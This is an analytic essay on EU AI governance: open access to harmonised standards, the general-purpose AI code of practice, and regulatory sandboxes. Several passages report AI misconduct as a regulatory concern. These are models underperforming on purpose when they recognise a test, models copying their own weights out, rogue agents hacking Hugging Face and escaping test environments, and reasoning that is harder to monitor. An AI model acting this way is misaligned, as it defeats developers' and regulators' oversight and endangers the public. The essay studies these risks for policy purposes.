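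If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because everyone must be able to know the law. It did not decide whether copyright protects standards, and the national bodies still sell them. DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286.

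The Commission reads the 2024 judgment as covering only cited standards. It holds that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and that it must refuse to release them where disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had left open whether a similar public interest might apply to minutes and lists of participants. For now, the public has a firm right to read a standard only after its content is settled. Anyone can comment on a draft before the vote, but the draft does not show which companies argued for a weaker requirement or what alternatives the committee rejected.

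### Who writes the AI standards

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint in July 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in the EU. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the committee to publish its experts' affiliations, its minutes and the clients of participating consultants, much as the Commission's expert groups must disclose their interests.

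The evidence does not settle whether the complaint about dominance is right. A questionnaire within JTC 21 in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a platform closed to the public, the Commission holds no official figures, and "independents" could include consultants who work for AI companies. The committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Numbers are also a rough measure of influence, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years.

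EU funding reduces this imbalance somewhat. The Commission gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small firms in standard-setting for all products, not just AI. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the work.

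CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman in an annex to the Commission's reply. Under their rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. They pointed out that every draft goes through a public enquiry and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These efforts help outsiders follow the timetable but not the arguments inside the committee.

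The Commission rejected the comparison with its expert groups. A ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret. Publishing each expert's employer would let the engineers stay on the committee and would hardly affect sales of standards, which the Commission also wants to protect.

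The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### Are frontier safety tests ready for standards?

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, with the same presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It instead refers developers to its code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

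The Commission's checklist can help show whether such a request would make sense. It calls for tests that are reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen do not yet meet this standard well. Their results vary with the testers' effort, so two competent teams might report different abilities for the same model. Tests for loss of control are further from meeting it, because researchers have not agreed on what to measure or what result should count as a pass.

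Some parts of the subject are more settled. A standard for protecting model weights could build on existing ones for information security. Another could define how to count training compute, which would help with the disputes over distillation and reinforcement learning. A third could cover internal responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to produce a checklist of who in a company should own, monitor and oversee risk. It also shows that this duty, although among the easier topics, still needed a lengthy legal interpretation in October 2026.

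Standards bodies could standardise the reporting of dangerous-capability tests before anyone agrees on pass marks. Testers might have to test a version of the model without its safeguards and record their prompts, tools, number of attempts and time spent. Another team could then repeat the test, and regulators could compare results across companies.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) warns against fixing detailed rules too early. It argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary because it makes developers, auditors and regulators work out together what an abstract requirement means. The argument seems stronger for testing frontier models than for hiring software, where people have studied unfair selection for decades. But until the requirements for frontier models are settled, developers decide how much testing is enough, and the public bears most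 of the risk if they decide badly.

Standards also take a long time to produce. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. If the Commission had requested a frontier standard in October 2026 and the work had taken as long, the standard would have arrived in March 2030. At the fourfold yearly growth mentioned earlier, the largest training runs would by then be more than 100 times bigger. Later standards may go faster, since JTC 21 has learned what the Commission will accept, but even the year from public draft to citation is a long time in frontier AI.

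An outdated frontier standard could be worse than none, because a developer that followed it would still enjoy the presumption of conformity even though the tests no longer suited its models. The Commission could withdraw the reference, perhaps fairly quickly, but it would then have only the act's general wording to rely on until the committee agreed on a replacement.

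## The European code of practice for the most capable models

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose AI models yet, so companies look to the code of practice for detail on what the AI Act requires. Article 55 of the act takes about half a page to set out the duties to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The code's safety and security chapter takes 40 pages to describe how a company can fulfil those duties.

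*Article 56* of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to help write the code, with support from civil society, academics and other companies. The act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could write binding common rules itself by implementing act. Companies that disliked a draft therefore had some reason to keep negotiating.

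### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office started the drafting in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. One working group handled transparency and copyright, and three handled safety and security. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the safety groups. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants sent over 1,600 written submissions and gave feedback in 40 workshops.

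The experts released three drafts before the final version. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that none of them satisfied the participants. Rights holders, for example, wanted strict technical rules on the use of copyrighted works in training, while developers wanted to choose their own methods. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced a last round of feedback through a survey, the working groups and workshops for providers.

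The experts missed the May deadline, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, a day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment that the code was adequate.

### The three chapters

The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The three chapters contain 40 measures. The transparency chapter includes a form for providers to record the technical information that the act requires.

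The copyright chapter has five measures. One commits signatories to use web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Rights holders object that robots.txt was not designed for this purpose and gives them too few options, but they have not agreed on a replacement. The code therefore also commits signatories to respect "other appropriate machine-readable protocols", an open-ended term that can cover a better method once one exists.

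### Frameworks, risks and acceptance criteria

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for signatories. The think tank CSET described it in July 2025 as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The first commitment is to write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must state at what points in training or use the company will run extra tests, what safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous, and when it expects them to reach the next level of danger.

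Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control of the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also search for other risks, using a list of examples that includes risks to privacy, democratic processes and the environment. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

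The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a model might reach a lower tier if it gives useful help to trained biologists, and a higher one if it lets a novice make a known pathogen. The company must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not develop, release or use the model further until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it.

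The code lets the company that wants to release a model decide how much risk is tolerable, a judgement that a licensing authority made in the Kalkar case. It does not set the risk tiers or a maximum probability of disaster, so the AI Office can question the company's reasons but has no agreed figure to measure them against.

### Evaluation and security

Signatories must try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. Their testers get a version with as few safeguards as possible and enough time to test it. The code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Signatories must also guard against a model recognising a test and deliberately performing badly.

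Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty. That exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but a shortage of evaluators would loosen the requirement for all companies at once.

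A signatory's security plans must cover at least insiders and outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The signatory must also consider any other attackers it expects. For the most capable models, these should include foreign intelligence services, though the code does not name them. The code counts AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company as insiders. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

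### Reports to the AI Office

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to proceed. The report contains all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

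A company that learns on 1 March 2027 that its next training run will pass the compute threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that date, it must approve its framework by 12 April and give the AI Office the full text within five business days, by 19 April. If it releases the model on 1 September, the Model Report is due the same day, or by 22 September if the company delivers an interim report at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

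The AI Office would see the company's general plan more than four months before release, but might see the report with evidence on the model only on release day. The code gives the office no right to approve a model beforehand. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

If a model is involved in a serious incident, the code sets these deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the company learns of the model's involvement:

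| Consequence | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company reports an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

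### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A board committee oversees the company's risk management. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors check the system and report to the board. The code presumes that a company with this structure has divided responsibility properly. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

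Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. They promise a healthy risk culture too, but the code lists signs of one, such as not retaliating against whistleblowers, only as examples.

The European Commission's 2026 study of this commitment interprets the text much as a lawyer would interpret a statute. It found that the division of roles most needs clarification. Voluntary guidance that needs this kind of interpretation has become somewhat like law.

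### What a signature changes

A company can refuse to sign the code without breaking the law. A signatory that departs from the code breaks the law only if it also fails to meet its duties under the act. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter describe it as one way to comply with part of those duties.

The AI Office and the AI Board found the code adequate, so a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and adherence creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory's measures fall short, though it would have to explain why a code it called adequate was not enough.

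The advantages of signing are mostly practical. For signatories, the European Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. It must also take their commitments into account if it sets a fine. In the first year, it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when its power to fine providers took effect.

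The original Article 56 let the Commission approve the code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU, though it was unclear what this would have meant for companies that had not signed. A 2026 amendment removed that power. The Commission can still write common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, but it is debatable whether that covers a code that was adequate in 2025 and has since become outdated.

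### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

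On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code, according to the lawyer Khayat. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Other large technology companies also complained that it went far beyond the Act, while some welcomed the final text. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also missing from the list of signatories.

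A provider that does not sign is not bound by the code's deadlines and procedures, but it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with the code's, so the provider will probably have to justify each difference. If Meta used only its own staff to test a model with systemic risk, for example, it would have to show why this was as good as the outside evaluation that signatories accept. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

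Companies that sign the code still need to explain their practices. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, as the date approached when the Commission could begin imposing fines, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code.

### Can the code keep up?

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. It can propose an update sooner if technology or risks change. In September 2026 the Commission was still publishing the July 2025 version as the current code.

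An update to the code applies only to companies that sign it, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act even if every developer objects, but it can make the code stricter only for developers that agree. Before proposing a stricter revision, the AI Office therefore has to consider that the code could lose signatories.

The code can adapt without a change to its text, because many of its measures require "at least" the state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This is closer to the strictest German standard than to the middle one, which is also called "state of the art". If researchers find a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, signatories should start using it even though the text has not changed. Signatories must also assess their frameworks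 every year, or earlier if a serious incident casts doubt on them. The AI Office can issue guidance on what the code means, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. Such guidance is probably the quickest way to change what the code requires, but it can't add a commitment that the signatories never made.

### Autonomous attacks and models that are hard to monitor

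*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, cited an incident in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The code covers attacks that an AI agent carries out on its own, though a little awkwardly. It defines cyber risk as a model enabling attacks, and its examples mostly concern human attackers who use the model as a tool. An agent that attacks on its own fits better under the loss of control risk. The reporting rules apply either way, since they cover any serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

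The code is weaker on near misses, which it defines as situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. An agent that left its test environment and did no harm would probably count as a near miss, unless it had copied its own weights. The company might then have to reassess its framework or update its Model Report, but no deadline of a few days would apply. For loss of control, near misses may be the only warning before a catastrophe, so changing how the code treats them seems the most useful revision for the next version.

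The Commission also asked the companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read these "chains of thought" for signs of dangerous plans. The drafters foresaw that this monitoring could stop working. Signatories must tell the AI Office about major changes that affect how well safeguards work, and the code's examples include a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

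That duty gives the AI Office information, but it does not stop a company from training such a model. A company whose case for safety depends on reading the model's reasoning would have to find another safeguard or conclude that the risk was unacceptable. But the company makes that assessment itself, so it could proceed if it were optimistic about its other safeguards.

### Company frameworks as a source of law

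Developers had written frameworks of this kind before the code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts led by Bengio. The frameworks commonly cover testing, safeguards and security. According to the update, many of the measures are voluntary, and the frameworks often fail to link a model's abilities to real-world harm. In a study it cites, companies kept their earlier promises on watermarking best and those on protecting model weights worst.

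| | Company's own policy | Framework under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The company decides | At least state of the art |
| Changes | At any time, for any reason | With a dated record of reasons, and notice to the AI Office within five business days |
| Acceptable risk | The company decides | The company decides, but must justify it and include a safety margin |
| If the company ignores it | Mainly public criticism, unless another law applies | Possible evidence that the company has broken the AI Act |

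The code's main addition is the last row. A company that ignores its own voluntary policy may harm its reputation, whereas a signatory that ignores its framework gives the AI Office a reason to investigate whether it has reduced systemic risk as Article 55 requires. The AI Office therefore judges the signatory partly against its own document.

Civil law systems have long accepted commercial custom as a minor source of law, and the code uses something similar. It defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods. If all of them relaxed a safeguard, best practice would drop too. The duty to match the state of the art limits this, because the state of the art depends on research as well as on what companies do. But in many places the code asks only for "appropriate" measures, and best practice can meet its definition of that word.

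Competition also puts pressure on company policies. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The European code contains no such exception. A signatory could still argue that its model adds little risk because a similar one is already available, and the code asks companies to study what competing models can do. The AI Office will have to decide how far to accept that argument. If it accepts the argument freely, the least careful developer will set the safety standard for the others.

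### Did companies have too much influence?

Critics can point to the provider workshops, the threats not to sign and the shortened list of mandatory risks. The first draft required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, while the final code mentions non-discrimination only as an example to consider. Marcelin and Apraxine report that civil society groups acknowledged improvements in the final version but remained dissatisfied.

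This does not prove that the companies dictated the result. Independent experts wrote the text, which kept outside evaluation and the promise not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, and some companies thought it went too far. But the voluntary form does give developers unusual leverage, because they can refuse to sign a code but can't opt out of a statute. A code without the largest developers would have been nearly useless, so the drafters had to write something those developers would accept.

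An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The code's defenders can reply that it already requires outside evaluators and random samples, and that the AI Office can ask for more. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. But a sample only shows how a model behaved in the tests the company chose to run. The letter is right that the AI Office needs staff who can repeat the important evaluations themselves.

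### Rules written outside Parliament

No elected body voted on the code, though members of the European Parliament followed the drafting through a joint working group, whose co-chairs welcomed the final text. The Commission responds that the code "does not impose obligations" and only explains duties that Parliament and the Council adopted. This is legally sound, but in practice the gap analysis makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Those companies have little chance of challenging the code directly, because EU courts generally annul only acts with binding legal effects. A company would have to wait for a decision against it and then argue that the Commission had treated the code as law.

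The more serious democratic gap concerns acceptable risk. In the Kalkar case, parliament had made the basic decision about the risk. The EU legislature required companies to reduce systemic risks but did not decide how much risk may remain. The experts who wrote the code did not decide this either, and could hardly have done so, since the choice would probably count as an essential element of the law. Companies therefore decide for each model, and the AI Office can correct their decisions only afterwards.

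## Regulatory sandboxes and experimental laws

Governments can relax a rule for a few firms for a limited time, watch what happens, and then decide whether to change it for everyone. They do this through regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, and through experimental laws, which expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

### Who may suspend a rule

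An official in a codified system can't release a firm from a statute, because the statute ranks above anything the official can issue. Belgium's constitution, for example, forbids the king, and therefore the government, to suspend laws or exempt anyone from them. A minister's promise not to enforce a rule would also give a firm little protection, since a competitor or an injured customer could still sue and the next minister could withdraw the promise. The legislature therefore has to authorise departures from a statute in advance.

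England's Bill of Rights of 1689 contains a similar ban, so the principle is not unique to civil law. But the UK's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 without a new act, because it writes much of its own rulebook and already had a statutory power to waive those rules.

Equal treatment is a second obstacle, because an exemption for selected firms puts their competitors at a disadvantage. France dealt with this by amending its constitution in 2003. The new Article 37-1 lets statutes and decrees contain experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2004 that parliament may use the clause to depart from equality before the law, with a view to extending the measure to everyone later. Parliament must define the experiment's purpose and conditions precisely enough and respect the rest of the constitution.

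France uses experimental laws for public security as well as to relax rules for business. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the police and transport operators use software that scans camera images for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The trial ran until 31 March 2025, and its official evaluators found uneven results. Parliament voted to extend it anyway. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had no link to the bill that contained it, and the government then put another extension into its bill for the 2030 winter games. An expiry date means that lawmakers must vote again to continue an experiment, but they can still disregard the evaluation.

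Germany puts experimentation clauses in individual statutes rather than in its constitution. A clause in the Passenger Transport Act lets the licensing authority approve departures from the act for a few years to test new kinds of transport. The shared minibus service MOIA started in Hamburg on that basis in 2019, and a 2021 reform permanently added such services to the act.

The German government has also sought a general law on real-world laboratories, the German term for such test schemes. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Erprobung von Innovationen in Reallaboren*, announced a Bundestag vote for 25 June on a coalition bill dating from May 2025. Parliament had passed the government's law by 8 July, according to Menhard (2026), in *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*. The law lets public authorities test new technologies, and Menhard objects that it conflicts with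 democratic principles, scientific standards and transparency. The objection about democratic principles relates to the doctrine of essential matters. The more statutes a general clause lets officials set aside, the more precisely parliament should define when they may do so.

Spain's AI sandbox needed only a government decree, Royal Decree 817/2023, because it did not suspend any existing legal requirements. Companies volunteered to test their systems against the requirements of the AI Act, which was still a draft when the government issued the decree in November 2023. Spain's earlier sandbox for financial services let firms run trials without the usual authorisation, so it needed an act of parliament.

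South Korea's scheme sets aside more rules. The National Assembly created its legal basis in 2018, and the first sandboxes opened in January 2019. A company can ask whether any rule applies to its product, and if the ministries do not answer within 30 days, it may assume that none does. If the rules are unclear or do not fit the product, the company can get temporary permission to sell it. If a rule forbids the product, the company can get an exemption for a trial. Permissions and exemptions last up to two years, and the ministry can renew them once. The company must take out insurance, and if the trial causes damage, it is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault.

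Japan's Diet created a three-year sandbox in 2018 and made it permanent in 2021. A company designs a small, short trial with consenting participants, and ministers confirm that it can go ahead under existing rules, so the sandbox mostly avoids suspending statutes. Electric scooter companies began this way on university campuses in 2019, then tested on public roads under a separate exemption scheme. The Diet amended the Road Traffic Act in 2022, and the new rules took effect in July 2023, nearly four years after the first campus test.

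### An AI Act sandbox from application to exit

A small company might want to use a national sandbox to test software it has built to rank job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk.

A company applies to the sandbox before putting its product on the market. The authority must decide within three months and can charge small firms only for exceptional costs. The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, the plan covers aims, timetable, methods and safeguards under the European Commission's draft rules. If the company wants to test the software on real applicants, the plan must include that test.

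During the test, officials explain what the law requires and help the company find and reduce risks, such as lower scores for older applicants. The data protection authority takes part because the software processes personal data. If a serious risk appears and the company can't reduce it, the authority running the sandbox can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office if it does.

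At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. Inspectors and independent assessors must take the report positively into account. But it gives no presumption of conformity, so a company that follows a cited harmonised standard has a stronger legal position. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, considers the lack of a presumption one of the main reasons companies might stay away.

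Authorities may not fine a company for breaching the AI Act during a sandbox test if it kept to the sandbox plan and followed their guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law supervised the test and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damages, so it would have to pay if its software wrongly rejected an applicant who then won a discrimination case.

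Researchers disagree about whether a sandbox can also relax the act's duties. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) write in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* that authorities may grant temporary exemptions, for example from documentation or logging. Ahern holds that authorities can't relax legal rules. Ahern's reading fits the act better, since protection from fines would be unnecessary if the duties did not apply. The act's clearest relaxation allows participants, under strict conditions, to reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain AI systems in the public interest.

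### A later deadline and unfinished rules

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. The final text of the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites Ahern's count from August 2025, which found one working sandbox, in Spain. Five more states were building one, and 16 had announced no plans. The Regulatory Review still counted only one working sandbox in May 2026.

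The new deadline leaves companies little time to benefit from a sandbox. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and the authority takes its full three months, the first participants enter on 2 November 2027. The duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, start on 2 December, so a company would have one month in the sandbox to learn how to meet them.

The Commission must also set common rules for sandboxes by implementing act. It published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The EU's data protection supervisor submitted formal comments on the draft in March (EDPS, 2026). The rules were still a draft in May 2026, and in July the Omnibus added sandbox governance to the subjects they must cover. National authorities have therefore had to hire staff and design their sandboxes without knowing the final requirements.

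On 9 September, the Commission proposed a separate recommendation covering sandboxes in every field, which Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the text in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation encourages clear entry conditions and procedures for stopping harmful tests, and it accepts temporary exemptions from legal requirements. It can't supply the legal authority for those exemptions, so each state still needs that authority in its own law. No national law can waive an EU regulation unless the regulation allows it.

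### What the results show

Spain's sandbox admitted 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. The Spanish supervisor, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidelines that December, but Marcelin reports no rule that changed as a result. Spain could not have changed the main rules itself, because they are in an EU regulation. The lessons from its sandbox can change those rules only if the Commission and the EU legislature act on them, which is why national authorities must send the AI Office yearly reports on their sandboxes.

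South Korea has far more cases. By early 2022, three years into the scheme, its government had approved about 630 projects, from shared kitchens to delivery robots, and reported that ministries had amended the relevant rules for about 130 of them, or roughly one in five. Many trials were still running, so the eventual share may well be higher. The figures come from the government that promotes the scheme, and they do not show how many of the rules the ministries would have changed anyway or whether the amendments were good.

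The best-known study of a sandbox's effects, by Cornelli and colleagues, covers the one run by the UK's financial regulator. The regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not yet done so. This partly addresses the concern that the regulator picked the most promising firms. Entry was associated with about 15% more capital raised, and firms became about 50% more likely to raise any.

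These figures measure fundraising and do not show whether sandboxes improve safety. Investors may have funded firms because the regulator had checked them, or merely because admission looked like official approval. The Regulatory Review reports the criticism that such schemes create a false appearance of legitimacy without addressing systemic risk. The UK is also a common law country whose regulator can waive many of its own rules, so the effect on fundraising may be smaller where a sandbox offers only advice and protection from fines.

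There is little evidence on the wider benefits of sandboxes. Ahern cites a World Bank report in which policymakers gave mixed accounts of whether financial sandboxes had increased competition. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) summarises legal scholar Hilary Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that gains for participating firms improved the wider regulatory system. *MARLA* concludes that authorities need to set goals in advance, keep negative results and have a fixed route for passing findings to the people who write the rules.

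In France, a sandbox has helped firms outside it without a change in the law. The data protection authority, the CNIL, runs yearly sandboxes in which it advises companies and public bodies. It worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. The CNIL then published recommendations for generative AI, including standard prompts that discourage users from entering personal data and filters that block sensitive terms. In Utah, a common law jurisdiction, the state's AI office can go beyond advice and exempt companies from state rules for up to two years. After the office's first projects on mental health, the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots.

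### Objections and replies

Legal rules should usually be foreseeable and the same for everyone in the same position. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, points out that trial and error fits poorly with this, and that equal treatment forbids privileges for selected firms. In one recent round, the CNIL accepted six of the more than fifteen applicants who wanted its close advice.

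Supporters can reply that the inequality is temporary, that firms compete for places under published criteria, and that the lessons then benefit everyone. This reply depends on whether authorities publish the lessons. The CNIL published its lessons, but under the AI Act, exit reports stay confidential unless both the company and the authority agree to release them, and the public gets only the authorities' yearly reports. Requiring a published summary of each exit report, without trade secrets, would make the unequal treatment easier to defend.

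Close cooperation may also lead regulators to adopt the companies' views. In a study of the Brazilian central bank's financial sandbox, summarised by Ruschemeier, Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin argue that private firms supply most of the initiative in such schemes, so the authority risks losing its own competence and coming to favour the firms' interests. In the EU, companies might also look for the most lenient national sandbox. An EU-wide sandbox would give them less reason to do so, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office set one up for the AI systems it supervises.

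Ruschemeier would ban big technology companies from sandboxes so that the schemes help challengers rather than dominant firms. That makes sense where the aim is market access, but it would be a mistake for frontier AI, because the biggest developers have the models that regulators most need to understand.

Sandboxes also take up the time of scarce experts. Officials have to understand each product in depth, and while they supervise a dozen companies, they are not inspecting the rest of the market. The World Bank suggests that innovation hubs, where officials answer firms' questions, can help far more small companies sooner. States can share the burden by running a joint sandbox, which the AI Act allows. This would help small countries most, but it would not increase the total number of experts.

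Others worry that few companies will apply to join a sandbox. The AI Act also lets companies test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox under a testing plan. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the company may normally treat the plan as approved. The Omnibus extended this route to more products. A company that wants quick data and little contact with officials will probably prefer it, and Ruschemeier notes that it may reduce interest in sandboxes. In the same journal issue, Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes argue that this kind of testing teaches regulators little, because companies use it mainly as a last step before release.

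Supporters respond that advice from the authority that will later inspect the product is valuable in itself, especially to a start-up that can't afford specialist lawyers. That seems right for small companies with unusual products. Large companies can pay for their own advice and have more secrets to protect.

### Why the model fits frontier AI badly

The AI Act's sandboxes are voluntary and meant for AI systems that are close to reaching the market. A frontier model's weights can be stolen, or its developer can lose control of it, before that stage, so the danger may have existed for months by the time a product built on the model is ready for a sandbox. The AI Office's planned sandbox comes closest to covering these models, since it would include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But it must give priority to small and medium-sized companies, so the leading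 developers would come after them.

A sandbox also limits harm by capping the number of users and the length of the trial. This works for hiring software, where a faulty test harms at most the applicants it ranks. It works less well for a model that could help design a pathogen, since a single malicious participant might be enough to cause the harm. A small test group also would not contain an AI agent that can reach the internet. Regulators can learn by trial and error only if society can recover from the errors. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole AI Act as a space for continuous experimentation and sets this beside recent warnings about extinction and loss of control from people close to the leading companies.

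The sandbox's origin suggests a better model. Ahern traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. Drug companies must run those trials in stages, starting with small groups, and need permission before selling a drug. Financial regulators kept the supervised testing but made it optional, which suited payment apps. For frontier AI, testing should probably be compulsory, as it is for medicines.

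### What a compulsory version would need

| | AI Act sandbox | Compulsory testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The company applies | The law requires it above a threshold |
| Timing | Before the product reaches the market | During training, before wide internal use and before release |
| Object of the test | An AI system | The model, with and without its safeguards |
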